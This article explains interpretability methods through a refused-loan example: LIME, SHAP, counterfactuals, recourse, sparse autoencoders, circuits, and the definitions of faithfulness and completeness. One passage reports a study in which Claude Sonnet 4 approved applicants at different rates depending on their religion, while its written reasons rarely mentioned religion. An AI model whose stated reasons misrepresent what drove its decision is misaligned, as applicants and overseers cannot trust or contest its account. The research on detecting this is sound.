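# Defining and Evaluating Interpretability Methods, and Their Use in Practice

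## Interpretability methods and the three levels of evaluation

Interpretability, or explainability, is the field of AI research that aims to make the behavior of models understandable to people. Most current models are built with machine learning, in which an algorithm uses data to find the rule that turns an input into an output, instead of a programmer writing that rule. In a large neural network, the rule consists of millions or billions of numbers, and a bank's compliance officer could inspect them all and still not know why the model rejected a particular customer.

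An interpretability method produces an account of how or why a model behaves as it does, in a form people can use. *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning* (Doshi-Velez and Kim, 2017) defines interpretability as the ability to explain a system to people in a way they can understand. Researchers still use the paper's scheme for testing interpretability methods.

### Five explanations of one refused loan

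Suppose a bank's model refuses a loan to an applicant who earns £30,000 a year, has some debt and has missed payments. Different interpretability methods will produce very different explanations of that refusal.

A feature attribution scores each part of the input by how much it mattered to the output. For this applicant, the scores might be −0.4 for income, −0.2 for debt and +0.1 for length of credit history, where a minus sign means a push towards refusal (the figures are invented). *Beyond the Black Box* (Tatsat and Shater, 2025) describes two common tools for scoring loan variables this way. LIME fits a simple linear model to the complex model's behavior around one case and takes the scores from the linear model. SHAP uses a rule from cooperative game theory for dividing a total among contributors.

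A puzzle in a conference tutorial by Kim and Doshi-Velez (2017), *Interpretable Machine Learning*, shows why such a rule is needed. A profit is the product of three numbers, which rise from 4 to 5, from 1 to 2 and from 3 to 4, so the profit rises from 12 to 40. Changing each number alone raises the profit by 3, 12 and 4, which adds up to 19. The other 9 of the total increase of 28 comes from the numbers changing together. SHAP's rule averages each number's effect over every order in which the three could change, which gives about 5.3, 15.8 and 6.8. A method with another rule would divide the 28 differently, so an attribution always depends partly on a convention.

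A counterfactual explanation describes a small change to the input that would have changed the output. In *Counterfactual Explanations Without Opening the Black Box*, Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017) give the example of an applicant who was refused a loan with an income of £30,000 but would have received it with an income of £45,000 and everything else the same. Giving this explanation doesn't require looking inside the model, and the applicant learns what to aim for. But there are usually many such changes, and the smallest may be one that the applicant cannot make. Wachter and colleagues therefore suggest that several varied counterfactuals will often help more than the closest one.

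Other methods do look inside. They matter most for large language models, which would read the application as text. (Lenders do not normally use these as standalone credit models, though researchers have tested them in that role.) As the model reads, each of its layers produces a long list of numbers, the activations. A single number in the list seldom stands for one thing, because the model stores more concepts than it has numbers. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a second, smaller network that rewrites the activations *x* as a longer list *h*, most of it zeros, and then rebuilds *x* from it:

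*h* = ReLU(*W*<sub>enc</sub>*x* + *b*),  *x′* = *W*<sub>dec</sub>*h*

ReLU sets negative values to zero. Training minimizes ‖*x* − *x′*‖² + α‖*h*‖₁. The first term penalizes poor reconstruction, and the second penalizes activity in *h* so that only a few entries are active at once. Another AI model then reads the passages on which an entry is most active and writes a label for that entry. The explanation of the refusal might be that an entry labeled "missed payments" was strongly active just before the answer.

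Such a list of labels can be incomplete. In *Fair outputs, Biased Internals*, Tripathy and Buckmann (2026) gave Google's Gemma-3-12B-IT model 1,500 pairs of invented mortgage applications that differed only in whether the name was typically Black or typically White. Approval rates were almost equal, at 27.1% and 27.3%. The researchers then took the average difference between the two groups' activations, magnified it 40 times and added it back in the middle layers. This turned nearly all of 32 approved applications with White-associated names into refusals. Yet when they searched with sparse autoencoders, they found no entry that stood for race. They suggest that either the information is spread over many entries or their autoencoders were too small to isolate it. The experiment shows that the model holds information about race that can change its decisions when magnified, but not that this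 information changes them at its ordinary strength.

A circuit is a part of the model's computation said to be responsible for one behavior. In the loan example, a circuit might include two attention heads (units that move information from one word's position to another) that carry the income figure to the place where the model produces its answer. Researchers look for circuits with activation patching. They run the model on the original application and on a copy with one fact changed, say an income of £45,000. Then they run the original again, but overwrite one component's activation with its value from the copy. If the answer shifts towards approval, that component carries information about income. In *Mechanistic interpretability of large language models*, Golgoon, Filom and Ravi Kannan (2024) used this technique on GPT-2 Small, an early language model, as it identified possible violations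 of fair-lending laws. Five attention heads in the last few layers played a significant role, three pushing towards the correct answer and two pushing away from it. The model was checking compliance, not deciding loans, and a list of five heads doesn't give an applicant a reason they could use.

Finally, a language model can write out its own reasons, often step by step before it answers. This account is the easiest to read, but it can be wrong about why the model gave its answer. In *Biases in the Blind Spot*, Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026) had Claude Sonnet 4 act as a loan officer on 2,500 synthetic applications and varied the applicant's religion. The model approved applicants from minority religions 3.7 percentage points more often. Where the decision flipped, only 12.4% of responses cited religion as a reason. In one pair, adding a sentence about religion changed the decision.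 The model's written reasons described the same debt-to-income ratio as an insurmountable problem in one version and as outweighed by good credit in the other.

A model can also give different reasons for different groups even when its decisions barely differ. *Hidden in the Reasons* (2026), an audit with real US mortgage applications, found that a Mistral model showed almost no gap in its decisions between neighborhoods, but gave more reasons for denial, and different ones, for applications from minority areas. Researchers call an explanation faithful when it matches what the model actually does, and fluent writing is not evidence that an explanation is faithful.

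### Why anyone wants an explanation

Many systems do not need to be interpretable. Doshi-Velez and Kim give ad servers, postal code sorting and aircraft collision avoidance as examples. In such cases, either a bad result has no serious consequences, or engineers have studied the problem so thoroughly that people trust the system even though it is imperfect.

They argue that the need arises from incompleteness, meaning that people cannot fully state what they want in a form that a computer can optimize or a tester can check. A bank can count defaults, but it cannot write down everything it means by a "fair" loan decision, and even if it protects the groups it has thought of, it may miss a bias that nobody considered. Safety is also hard to specify because no one can list every situation in which a complex system might fail. Sometimes the stated goal is only a stand-in for the real one, as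 when developers optimize a clinical system for cholesterol control and leave out whether patients will keep to the treatment.

Doshi-Velez and Kim distinguish incompleteness from uncertainty. Engineers can quantify the uncertainty in an estimate of a missile's position and reason with it. They can't do this for a consideration that is missing from the problem, and more data of the same type will not supply it. An explanation gives people a chance to notice what is missing. In their tutorial, Kim and Doshi-Velez acknowledge that once researchers have turned an aim such as privacy into a formal criterion, they can test for it directly and may no longer need interpretability.

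The tutorial's main example is a medical case from *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015). In the mid-1990s, a project trained several models to predict which pneumonia patients were likely to die, so that hospitals could admit those at high risk and treat the others as outpatients. Neural networks were the most accurate. On one dataset they scored 0.86, compared with 0.77 for logistic regression, a much simpler method, on a scale where 1 is a perfect ranking of patients by risk and 0.5 is chance. But a rule-based model trained on the project's data contained the strange rule that patients with a history of asthma had a *lower* risk of death.

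The pattern was real, because doctors considered asthmatics with pneumonia high-risk and usually sent them straight to intensive care, where the treatment worked so well that they died less often than other patients. A model that used this pattern to decide on admission could have sent home the patients who most needed a bed. Accuracy scores on the project's data would not have exposed the problem, because the test cases contained the same pattern. Caruana (2017) points out in *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care* that the prediction would have suited an insurer that wanted to forecast costs. It was wrong only for the hospital's purpose, which the data did not specify.

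The team knew how to repair the asthma problem in the neural network, but they abandoned the network because they could not tell what other patterns it had learned. For example, pregnant women may also have received prompt care and so appeared to be at low risk. The team inferred that the network had learned the asthma pattern without observing it in the network directly. Anyone could see that the readable rule was odd, but it took doctors to explain where the pattern came from.

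### Explaining a model afterwards or building a readable one

All five accounts of the refused loan are post-hoc explanations, made after training for a model that was not designed to be readable. The alternative is an inherently interpretable model, whose decision rule is simple enough to read directly. Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, argues that society should use inherently interpretable models wherever the stakes are high, because explaining opaque models is likely to perpetuate bad practice.

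Caruana and colleagues reanalyzed the pneumonia data with a model of this type, a generalized additive model, which adds up one curve per input plus a few terms for pairs of inputs. In a loan version, an officer could look up how much an income of £30,000 adds to the predicted risk, then do the same for the debt. The asthma effect was visible in the pneumonia model, and an expert could delete or redraw it. The model also showed similar, equally suspicious effects for chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain, which the 1990s rules had not revealed.

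Readability did not reduce accuracy here either. The additive model scored 0.857, compared with 0.846 for random forests, a standard opaque method, and 0.843 for logistic regression. But this was the easier comparison, because the old neural networks had led logistic regression by only about 0.02 on this dataset.

A simple form does not guarantee an understandable model, however. *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (2016) disputes the common assertion that linear models are interpretable and deep networks are not. Kim and Doshi-Velez had their audience follow a decision tree with three questions by hand, and later one with more than twenty, then asked what the larger tree's overall logic was. Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, prefer readable models where they are feasible, but note that large language models have no known readable-by-design version, which often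 leaves post-hoc methods as the only option.

### Three levels of evaluation

A single decision can have many possible explanations, so researchers need a way to test which ones are good. Doshi-Velez and Kim observed that researchers mostly relied on a sense of "you'll know it when you see it", and proposed three levels of testing instead.

| Level | Who takes part | What researchers measure | Cost |
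|---|---|---|---|
| Application-grounded | Domain experts, on the real task or a shortened version of it | Success at the task, such as errors found or discrimination reduced | High: experts' time and careful experimental design |
| Human-grounded | Usually lay people, on a simplified task | Which explanation people prefer; whether they can predict the model's output, or say what would change it | Medium: participants are cheaper and easier to find, but studies still take time and ethical approval |
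| Functionally-grounded | Nobody | A formal property that stands in for quality, such as how few elements an explanation has | Low: computation only |

For the loan model, an application-grounded test might give lawyers a set of real refusals and measure whether the explanations help them find the discriminatory ones. Doshi-Velez and Kim add a demanding baseline, which is how much explanations written by other people would have helped. A human-grounded test might show members of the public an application with its attribution scores and ask them to guess the model's decision. They should guess what the model did, even where it was wrong, because the test measures how well they understand the model, not how well they understand credit. A functionally-grounded test might just count the inputs with nonzero scores.

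Functionally-grounded tests are proxy evaluations, and Doshi-Velez and Kim consider them most appropriate once people have already validated the type of model or explanation in question, for instance in human-grounded experiments. A researcher can report a more accurate decision tree as progress in interpretability only if earlier evidence shows that people can use such trees. Human-grounded tests also need support, because their simplified tasks have to keep what matters about the real one. The tutorial's example of the concern is whether an explanation with five elements saves more patients than one with ten. Doshi-Velez and Kim do allow functionally-grounded tests without prior validation when a method is still immature or when experiments on people would be unethical. Even then, researchers should claim only what the test supports.

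To gather the missing evidence, Doshi-Velez and Kim imagined a large table that researchers could use to work out which properties of an explanation matter for which tasks. Its rows would be real tasks, its columns would be methods, and each cell would record how well the method worked for the task. They conceded that filling the table would be expensive, because every cell requires an experiment in a real application.

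Nine years later, Moshkovitz and colleagues still describe the levels as isolated from one another. They used a language model to classify 617 explainability papers from three leading machine learning conferences in 2023 and 2024. About 56% claimed to test faithfulness, while 11% included a user study. A paper without participants may rely on another study's experiment, but they find that researchers often optimize such scores without checking whether better scores bring any practical benefit. They propose treating the usefulness of a property like sparsity or stability for a particular task as a hypothesis, which researchers should confirm with people who do that task before using the score as a substitute for testing with them.

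## Stating what is explained, to whom and for what

Researchers can't check whether an explanation is useful for a task until someone specifies the task. Many papers omit this. Of the 617 papers that Moshkovitz and colleagues surveyed, 77% proposed a new method, but only 11% contained any formal definition of what an explanation should achieve.

### Five aims under one word

Zachary Lipton argues in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* that "interpretability" is not a single concept. Researchers use the word for at least five aims:

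- Trust. If trusting a loan model only means believing that it is accurate, an accuracy test is enough and nobody needs an explanation. But a bank that wants to let the model work unsupervised also has to know which cases it gets wrong. If it fails on applications that a loan officer would have judged correctly, the officer should stay involved.
- Causality. Models learn associations, and researchers hope that explanations will suggest causes, which they can then test by experiment.
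- Transferability. The model has to keep working when conditions change, including when people react to it. Borrowers can improve their debt ratio by asking for higher credit limits and spending no more than before, which doesn't make them any better able to repay.
- Informativeness. A person makes the decision, and the explanation gives that person more to work with than the bare output, such as a few similar past cases.
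- Fair and ethical decisions. People want assurance that a decision met ethical standards, and a way to contest it if it did not. For that, the explanation has to make claims that someone could show to be false.

An explanation can serve one of these aims but not another. For example, an explanation that lists similar past cases may help a loan officer without revealing anything about how the model works, but it gives a refused applicant little to contest.

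Even one person can want an explanation for several purposes. Wachter and colleagues name three for someone who receives an automated decision: to understand it, to contest it, and to learn what would bring a better result next time. The choice of explanation also depends on the audience. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) point out in *Why Should I Trust You?* that machine learning practitioners may be able to read a small Bayesian network (a diagram of which variables depend on which), while lay people may be more comfortable with a few weighted features.

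Moshkovitz and colleagues therefore ask anyone who proposes a method to specify what it explains and to whom. The statement doesn't have to be mathematical. If the explanation is meant to support a decision, they also want to know which action it makes possible. "Our method explains credit decisions" would not pass. These invented statements would:

| Behavior to explain | Audience | What they will do with the explanation | The method has failed if |
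|---|---|---|---|
| One refusal | The applicant | Change something and reapply | The applicant makes the change and the model still refuses |
| A gap in refusal rates between neighborhoods | A compliance officer | Decide whether to withdraw the model | The officer clears a model that discriminates |
| Approved loans that ended in default | The model's developer | Correct the training data and retrain | The retrained model makes the same mistakes |

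The last column is easy to write once the other three are there, and impossible to write without them.

### Where definitions are missing

Moshkovitz and colleagues find definitions missing at three levels. The most general is the word "explanation" itself. Researchers do not agree on whether any information about a model can count as one, and Doshi-Velez and Kim wrote in 2017 that a formal definition "remains elusive". The second level is the particular type of explanation. Feature attribution has no agreed standard for what a score should measure, and the "concepts" sought with sparse autoencoders are just as loosely defined. The third level is free parameters, the settings a user must choose before running a method. For example, nobody has formally connected the value of the sparsity weight α in a sparse autoencoder to what the resulting labels explain. In Moshkovitz and colleagues' survey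 of 34 researchers and practitioners, nine said it was unclear how to choose a method's parameters.

Without a standard for attribution scores, it can be impossible to say whether one is right. In *Regional Explanations*, Amoukou and Brunel (2026) study models that apply different formulas to different groups of cases. Suppose a lender uses one formula for salaried applicants and another for the self-employed. Only the second formula counts years in business, adding three points for each year. Half of all applicants are self-employed, and the average applicant has two years in business. One salaried applicant once ran a shop for four years.

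SHAP averages over two orders here, since either fact could become known first. If the four years come first, the expected points rise from 3 to 6, because the applicant might still turn out to be self-employed. If the salary comes first, the years add nothing. The average of 3 and 0 is 1.5, so SHAP credits the applicant's years in business with 1.5 points, even though the formula never uses them.

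Amoukou and Brunel object to scores like this and show that both SHAP and LIME produce them even when the computation is exact and the features are independent. A defender of SHAP could reply that 1.5 is the correct answer to a question about applicants in general. More computation won't settle this disagreement, because it is about what "important for this applicant" means.

### LIME and the width of the neighborhood

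LIME has become the standard example of an undefined parameter. Garreau and von Luxburg (2020), in *Looking Deeper into Tabular LIME*, break the method into four steps:

1. Create altered copies of the input.
2. Run the model on each copy.
3. Weight each result by how close the copy is to the original.
4. Fit a simple model, usually a linear one, to the weighted results, and report its largest coefficients as the explanation.

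In the notation of Ribeiro and colleagues, slightly simplified, LIME looks for the simple model *g* that minimizes

Σ<sub>*z*</sub> π(*z*) (*f*(*z*) − *g*(*z*))² + Ω(*g*),  where π(*z*) = exp(−*D*(*x*, *z*)² / σ²)

Here *f* is the bank's model, *x* is the application, *z* is an altered copy and *D* is the distance between the two. Ω keeps *g* simple, in practice by capping the number of features it may use. Ribeiro and colleagues suggest that the cap could be as large as the user can handle. The width σ, which controls how fast a copy's weight falls with distance, is much harder to choose than the cap.

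A small invented case shows how much depends on it. An applicant earns £30,000, and LIME tries four other incomes. The model's approval probability is 40% at £28,000 and 30% at £32,000, but 20% at £20,000 and 60% at £40,000. A little more income lowers the applicant's chances, and a lot more raises them. (The standard version of LIME for tabular data also sorts each number into ranges, which this example leaves out.) Fitting a straight line by weighted least squares gives these results:

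| Width σ | Weight of the two near incomes | Weight of the two far incomes | Effect of an extra £1,000 on approval |
|---|---|---|---|
| £4,000 | 0.78 | 0.002 | −2.2 percentage points |
| £5,660 | 0.88 | 0.04 | 0 |
| £20,000 | 0.99 | 0.78 | +1.8 percentage points |

Each line is the best fit for its width. Depending on σ, the applicant would hear that income counted against them, made no difference or counted in their favor.

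Wachter and colleagues compare the problem to answering a driver who asks which way is north, where the right answer depends on how far the driver wants to go. Pointing is good enough for a short trip. On a longer trip, a road that starts out northward may double back, and a driver going very far should ignore the compass and head for the main road between cities.

The same effect occurs with real data. Amoukou and Brunel trained a random forest on a German dataset of 1,000 credit applicants with 20 features each and ran LIME twice, halving the width the second time. A fifth of the coefficients changed sign. Gaudel, Galárraga and colleagues (2022), in *s-LIME*, explained a wine classifier at three widths. Raising the width from 0.75 to 100 changed the order of the features. At 0.1, every score was zero because nearly all the weight fell on the original input, which left LIME nothing to fit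 a slope to.

Users will find little guidance on choosing the width. According to *Defining Locality for Surrogates in Post-hoc Interpretablity* (2018), LIME's default is 0.75 times the square root of the number of features, or 3 for a model with 16 features. Gaudel and colleagues note that the 0.75 comes "with no further explanation". *Green LIME* (2025) recommends a small width when the model is highly non-linear, and *Beyond Linear Surrogates* (2025) found in tests on five datasets that LIME's local accuracy fell quickly as the width grew. In a simulation with a known structure, *Conditional Local Importance by Quantile Expectations* (2024) found that smaller widths recovered the structure more clearly. But the wine example shows that a width can also be too small, and the 2024 paper notes that there is no widely accepted criterion for choosing one on real data, where the structure is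 unknown.

Accuracy cannot be the only criterion. A straight line usually fits a small region better than a large one, so a good fit does not show that the region is the one the user asked about.

Some researchers have tried to give the width a meaning. In *Probabilistic Linear Explanations* (2026), each setting corresponds to the share of features that change, from about one in seven to half across the tested range. A user could then ask how the model treats applications that differ from theirs in one feature out of seven. LIME's error was 1.2 to 1.6 times that of the paper's own methods at every setting, and this comparison makes sense only because the neighborhood is explicit.

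Gaudel and colleagues changed how LIME draws its copies so that, as the width shrinks, the scores approach the gradient, the rate at which the output changes with each feature at that exact point. This definition is precise but doesn't suit every model. A random forest's output changes in steps, so its gradient is zero nearly everywhere, and Gaudel and colleagues concede that the resulting scores are mathematically consistent but useless. They advise users of such models to choose a larger width, which leaves users to decide how large it should be.

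### The counterfactual as a minimization

Moshkovitz and colleagues give counterfactual explanations as an example of a type with a well-specified objective. Wachter and colleagues write it as

arg min<sub>*x′*</sub> max<sub>λ</sub> λ(*f*(*x′*) − *y′*)² + *d*(*x*, *x′*)

where *x* is the original application, *x′* is the altered one and *y′* is the score the applicant wants. The first term penalizes missing that score. The second penalizes large changes. In practice, a program solves for *x′* again and again while raising λ, until the score is close enough to the target.

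For the distance *d*, they suggest dividing the absolute change in each feature by that feature's median absolute deviation (its typical distance from the median in the data) and summing the results. The division makes features in different units, such as pounds and years, comparable. Summing absolute values instead of squares tends to leave most features unchanged, which keeps the explanation short.

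Suppose a model gives 2 points for every £1,000 of income, takes away 5 for every £1,000 of debt, gives 3 for every year of age, and approves at 125 points. An applicant aged 25 earns £30,000 and owes £8,000. The score is 60 − 40 + 75 = 95, which is 30 points short. If the median absolute deviations are £10,000, £3,000 and 10 years, the single changes that would close the gap are:

| Feature changed | From | To | Distance |
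|---|---|---|---|
| Income | £30,000 | £45,000 | 15 ÷ 10 = 1.5 |
| Debt | £8,000 | £2,000 | 6 ÷ 3 = 2 |
| Age | 25 | 35 | 10 ÷ 10 = 1 |

Combining changes doesn't shorten the distance, because age yields the most points per unit of distance. The closest counterfactual is therefore "if you had been 35, you would have got the loan". This is a correct solution and true of the model, but the applicant can't act on it.

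Counterfactuals also have a free parameter, because someone has to choose the distance *d*. Wachter and colleagues trained a neural network to predict law students' first-year grades from their earlier grades, entrance exam score and race, then asked what changes to these inputs would give each student an average prediction. For one strong student, an ordinary squared distance gave a counterfactual with an earlier grade average of −1.6. The distance they recommend left the grades unchanged and lowered the exam score from 48 to 32.4. The choice of distance matters, but unlike LIME's width, it has a plain meaning. It defines what counts as a small change, so an applicant or a regulator can dispute it.

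For the Black students in this experiment, the recommended counterfactuals included changing their race to white. This is useless as advice, but it shows that the prediction depended on race, which could help a student contest the result. Wachter and colleagues caution that counterfactuals do not provide the statistical evidence needed to assess a whole system for racial bias.

### Limiting the answer to feasible changes

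Ustun, Spangher and Liu (2018), in *Actionable Recourse in Linear Classification*, start from the purpose of getting a different decision. They define recourse as a person's ability to change a model's decision by altering inputs that the person can act on, and they search for it by solving

min cost(*a*; *x*)  subject to  *f*(*x* + *a*) = +1 and *a* ∈ *A*(*x*)

Here *a* is the change, +1 stands for approval, and *A*(*x*) is the set of changes feasible for this person. The set allows no change in age, and it allows education to increase but not decrease.

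With age fixed, the closest change for the applicant above is to raise their income to £45,000. If they can add at most £5,000 to their income, the best plan is to add the full £5,000 and pay off £4,000 of debt, which gives 70 − 20 + 75 = 125 points. If they can pay off only £3,000, they can reach only 120 points, and no feasible change will get them the loan.

For linear models, the method of Ustun and colleagues either finds the easiest feasible change or proves that none exists. The proof depends on the limits someone has set for the applicant, so a wrong guess about what people can earn or repay invalidates it. For non-linear models, they suggest replacing the model with a local linear approximation, as LIME does. This may find workable changes but can't prove that none exist.

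One test of the method used records of 30,000 credit card customers. The most accurate model turned down one customer who would have been approved if their latest payment had been $790 instead of nothing. A payment of $515 would have been enough if the customer had also had a zero balance in two of the last six months instead of one.

Other customers had no way to gain approval. Ustun and colleagues varied a penalty that makes a model use fewer features, and found that it hardly affected the error rate but could leave some people without recourse. They traced the problem to a feature recording whether a person had *ever* defaulted, which nobody can change once they have. A developer could replace it with one for *recent* defaults. In another experiment, they left people under 35 out of the training data. The median young adult would then have had to move at least one feature by 66 percentiles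 to gain approval, compared with 14 when the training data included everyone.

Recourse does not cover everything an applicant may want to know. Ustun and colleagues stress that the easiest change that would gain approval need not reflect the main reason for the refusal. US lenders must give that reason to people they turn down. For example, someone refused mainly for a long record of missed payments might gain approval most easily by asking for a smaller loan. A lender that wants to give both the reason and the advice needs two explanations, each with its own test.

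### One definition or many

Some researchers doubt that the field could have or needs a single definition, because people want explanations for such different purposes. Peng (2017), in *When do we need interpretability?*, contrasts film recommendations, where all that matters is whether the viewer likes the film, with research on air pollution and lung cancer, which may require a more interpretable model. Amoukou and Brunel write that variable importance has no ground truth because a variable can be important in several senses, and that the choice of measure should depend on the context and goals. Undefined methods can also be useful. In an experiment by Ribeiro and colleagues, people with no training in machine learning used LIME to pick the better of two text classifiers without being told what the width meant.

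Lipton accepts that there is no single concept of interpretability and concludes that every claim about it must specify its own definition. For a post-hoc method, this means stating a clear objective and showing evidence that the explanations achieve it. Moshkovitz and colleagues similarly want each evaluation to specify its task, its audience and what counts as success, and they don't want one universal benchmark.

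This reply is convincing, because nobody can choose a measure to fit the context until someone has described the context. The experiment with the text classifiers also supports it. Although the width had no stated meaning, the task was well defined. Participants had to choose the classifier that would do better on new data, and the researchers could count how many chose correctly. Their success is evidence that LIME helps with that choice, but not evidence about whether a refused applicant should believe the minus sign next to their income.

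## Defining faithfulness, completeness and robustness

An applicant who reads that minus sign needs to know whether it matches what the bank's model did. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) calls an explanation faithful if it accurately represents the reasoning behind a model's prediction, and plausible if people find it convincing. Its example of the danger is a judge who sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, with an explanation that is plausible but unfaithful. The judge believes the explanation, which has legal consequences for the defendant.

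### Faithfulness and plausibility

An explanation can be useful without being faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. People would trust the answers with sensible-looking highlights, so they would make better decisions with the system than without it, even though the highlights have nothing to do with how the model reached its answers.

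Jacovi and Goldberg want to keep human judgment out of tests of faithfulness, because people could only tell whether an explanation matched the model if they already understood the model. They also reject comparisons with the evidence that people think a model should use, because a faithful explanation of a bad decision should show the bad reasoning behind it.

They found no agreed formal definition of faithfulness. Instead, they identified three assumptions behind the tests that researchers were using:

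- Two models make the same predictions if and only if they reason in the same way. A method is then unfaithful if it explains two such models differently.
- A model makes similar decisions on similar inputs if and only if its reasoning is similar. A method is then unfaithful if it gives different explanations for similar inputs and outputs.
- Some parts of an input matter more than others, and they contribute independently. Erasing the parts with the highest scores should then change the decision.

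All three tests can give the wrong result. Suppose two lending models reject exactly the same applicants, one because of their income and the other because of their postcode, which correlates with income. A method that explained the two models differently would be correct, but it would fail the first test.

An explanation is simpler than the model it describes, so it loses information, and a critic can nearly always find an input where it doesn't match the model's behavior. Jacovi and Goldberg consider such counterexamples unproductive. They want researchers to measure degrees of faithfulness, so that a method could count as faithful enough for a given model, task or group of inputs.

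### Completeness, robustness and minimality

Three other properties are easier to define. In this table, φ is the list of attribution scores, *b* is a baseline input such as an average applicant, and *z* is any input close to *x*.

| Property | Formal statement | A purpose that needs it |
|---|---|---|
| Faithfulness | None agreed | Contesting a decision, or finding out what a model has learned |
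| Completeness | Σ<sub>*j*</sub> φ<sub>*j*</sub> = *f*(*x*) − *f*(*b*) | Dividing up an amount, such as an insurance premium |
| Robustness | ‖φ(*x*) − φ(*z*)‖ ≤ *L*‖*x* − *z*‖ for some fixed *L* | Auditing, where similar customers should get comparable explanations |
| Minimality | No *x′* with the desired output has a smaller *d*(*x*, *x′*) | Advising an applicant on what to change |

Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, describe completeness as a check that the scores account for the whole output. They consider it clearly desirable when people use the output as a number, such as in a model that sets insurance premiums. Moshkovitz and colleagues use the word more broadly, for whether an explanation covers enough for its purpose. A heat map of a mammogram may correctly mark a lesion that the radiologist had already found, yet give no help with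 the diagnosis or with what to do next. It would be incomplete in this broader sense even if its scores accounted for the whole output.

The formula for robustness is one common way to express the second of Jacovi and Goldberg's assumptions. *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences* (Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje, 2017) gives an example of a method that violates it. In the example, a unit outputs 0 until its input reaches 10, after which the output rises one for one with the input. One popular attribution method multiplies the gradient by the input. Its score is 0 when the input is just below 10 and slightly more than 10 when the input is just above 10, although the output barely changes.

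But more robustness is not always better. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, cite a proof by Fokkema and colleagues that attributions which vary continuously can fail as guides to recourse near a model's decision boundary. The changes an applicant should make to get a different decision can reverse there, and a continuous attribution can't switch abruptly to match.

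Counterfactual explanations aim for minimality. Minimality and faithfulness together are still not enough, since the advice to be ten years older had both. Moshkovitz and colleagues note that some users may not need faithfulness at all, for instance if they only want to know whether to rely on a particular output. The imaginary system with the punctuation marks would be good enough for these users.

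### One refusal with two sufficient reasons

Even exact definitions can give different scores for the same decision. Suppose a model outputs 1, meaning refusal, if an applicant has a missed payment or a bankruptcy on record, and 0 otherwise. The applicant being scored has both, and the baseline applicant has neither. Shrikumar and colleagues use a small network with this behavior to show how some attribution methods miss important inputs.

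The simplest method removes one input at a time and records the change in output. Without the missed payment, the bankruptcy still causes a refusal, so the missed payment scores *f*(1, 1) − *f*(0, 1) = 1 − 1 = 0. The bankruptcy also scores 0, for the same reason.

The Shapley value is SHAP's average over every order of adding the inputs. Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020), in *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, write it as

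φ<sub>*i*</sub> = (1/*M*!) Σ<sub>*R*</sub> [*v*(*S*<sub>*R*</sub> ∪ {*i*}) − *v*(*S*<sub>*R*</sub>)]

Here *M* is the number of features, *R* is one possible order, *S*<sub>*R*</sub> is the set of features that come before *i* in that order, and *v*(*S*) is the output when only the features in *S* are present. With two features there are two orders:

| Order | Missed payment adds | Bankruptcy adds |
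|---|---|---|
| Missed payment first | 1 − 0 = 1 | 1 − 1 = 0 |
| Bankruptcy first | 1 − 1 = 0 | 1 − 0 = 1 |
| Average | 1/2 | 1/2 |

The Shapley values are complete because they sum to 1, the full change from the baseline, while the removal scores are incomplete because they sum to 0.

Both calculations are correct, but they measure different things. Removal shows whether the decision would change if one record disappeared, which is what the applicant needs to know when deciding whether to clear a bankruptcy. The Shapley value divides responsibility for the refusal between the two records. The two results are easy to confuse. A compliance officer could take the zeros to mean that the model doesn't use bankruptcy, and the applicant could take the 1/2 to mean that clearing the bankruptcy would get them halfway to a loan. Neither list shows that clearing both records would reverse the decision.

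Requiring completeness doesn't settle the matter, because many methods satisfy it. Sundararajan and colleagues proposed integrated gradients, which adds up the gradient along a straight line from the baseline to the input:

φ<sub>*i*</sub> = (*x*<sub>*i*</sub> − *b*<sub>*i*</sub>) ∫₀¹ ∂*f*(*b* + α(*x* − *b*))/∂*x*<sub>*i*</sub> dα

Integrated gradients and Shapley values assign credit differently for a model that outputs the smaller of two numbers. When the inputs change from a baseline of (0, 0) to (1, 3), the output rises from 0 to 1. Integrated gradients gives all the credit to the first number because it stays the smaller one along the straight line from baseline to input. Shapley values give each number half the credit. Sundararajan and colleagues admit that preferring either result seems "somewhat subjective".

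### What complete scores can't reveal

People often read an attribution as a guide to what the model would do if a feature changed. Bilodeau and colleagues examined whether this works for methods that are both complete and linear, such as SHAP and integrated gradients. A method is linear in this sense if, when a model adds up separate functions of each feature, each feature's score depends only on its own function.

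A hypothetical model that uses only income shows the difficulty. It approves applicants who earn £30,000 with a probability of 40%, and its average approval probability over all applicants is also 40%. If that average is the baseline, completeness forces the score for income at £30,000 to be 40 − 40 = 0. But the approval probability could be rising, falling or flat around £30,000, because the model's behavior at much higher or lower incomes can bring the average back to 40% in each case.

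Bilodeau and colleagues prove more generally that, for any behavior near an input and any score, some model has both. Their proof makes two assumptions. First, the feature must vary continuously around the input, and the baseline must include values outside the range the user is asking about. Second, the class of possible models must be rich enough to combine the local behavior with simple piecewise linear behavior elsewhere, as neural networks of reasonable size are.

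Now suppose a user has a rule for deciding from the scores alone which of two behaviors a model has, such as "approval rises with income" or "approval falls with income". The theorem is that

specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity

Sensitivity is the rule's probability of recognizing the second behavior, in the worst case over all models that have it. Specificity is the corresponding probability for the first behavior. Flipping a coin gives 0.5 for each, which reaches the limit, so no rule can guarantee better results than guessing.

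This is a worst-case result, and real trained models might be easier to interpret, so Bilodeau and colleagues trained ten networks on each of eight datasets. They tested whether attributions revealed which way to move a feature and whether the output was sensitive to it. SHAP and integrated gradients performed close to chance in almost every experiment. LIME and plain gradients sometimes did much better on tabular data, but on images every method performed close to chance.

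The theorem does not cover several cases. If the model is linear, most methods recover its behavior correctly. The gradient is reliable for sufficiently small changes, because it depends only on the model's behavior near the input. A user can also skip attribution and query the model repeatedly. Bilodeau and colleagues calculate that about 20,000 queries would detect sensitivity to a group of ten features more than 90% of the time, with no false alarms, provided that the output can't change faster than the inputs. A few altered applications would often be enough to test the effect of one applicant's income.

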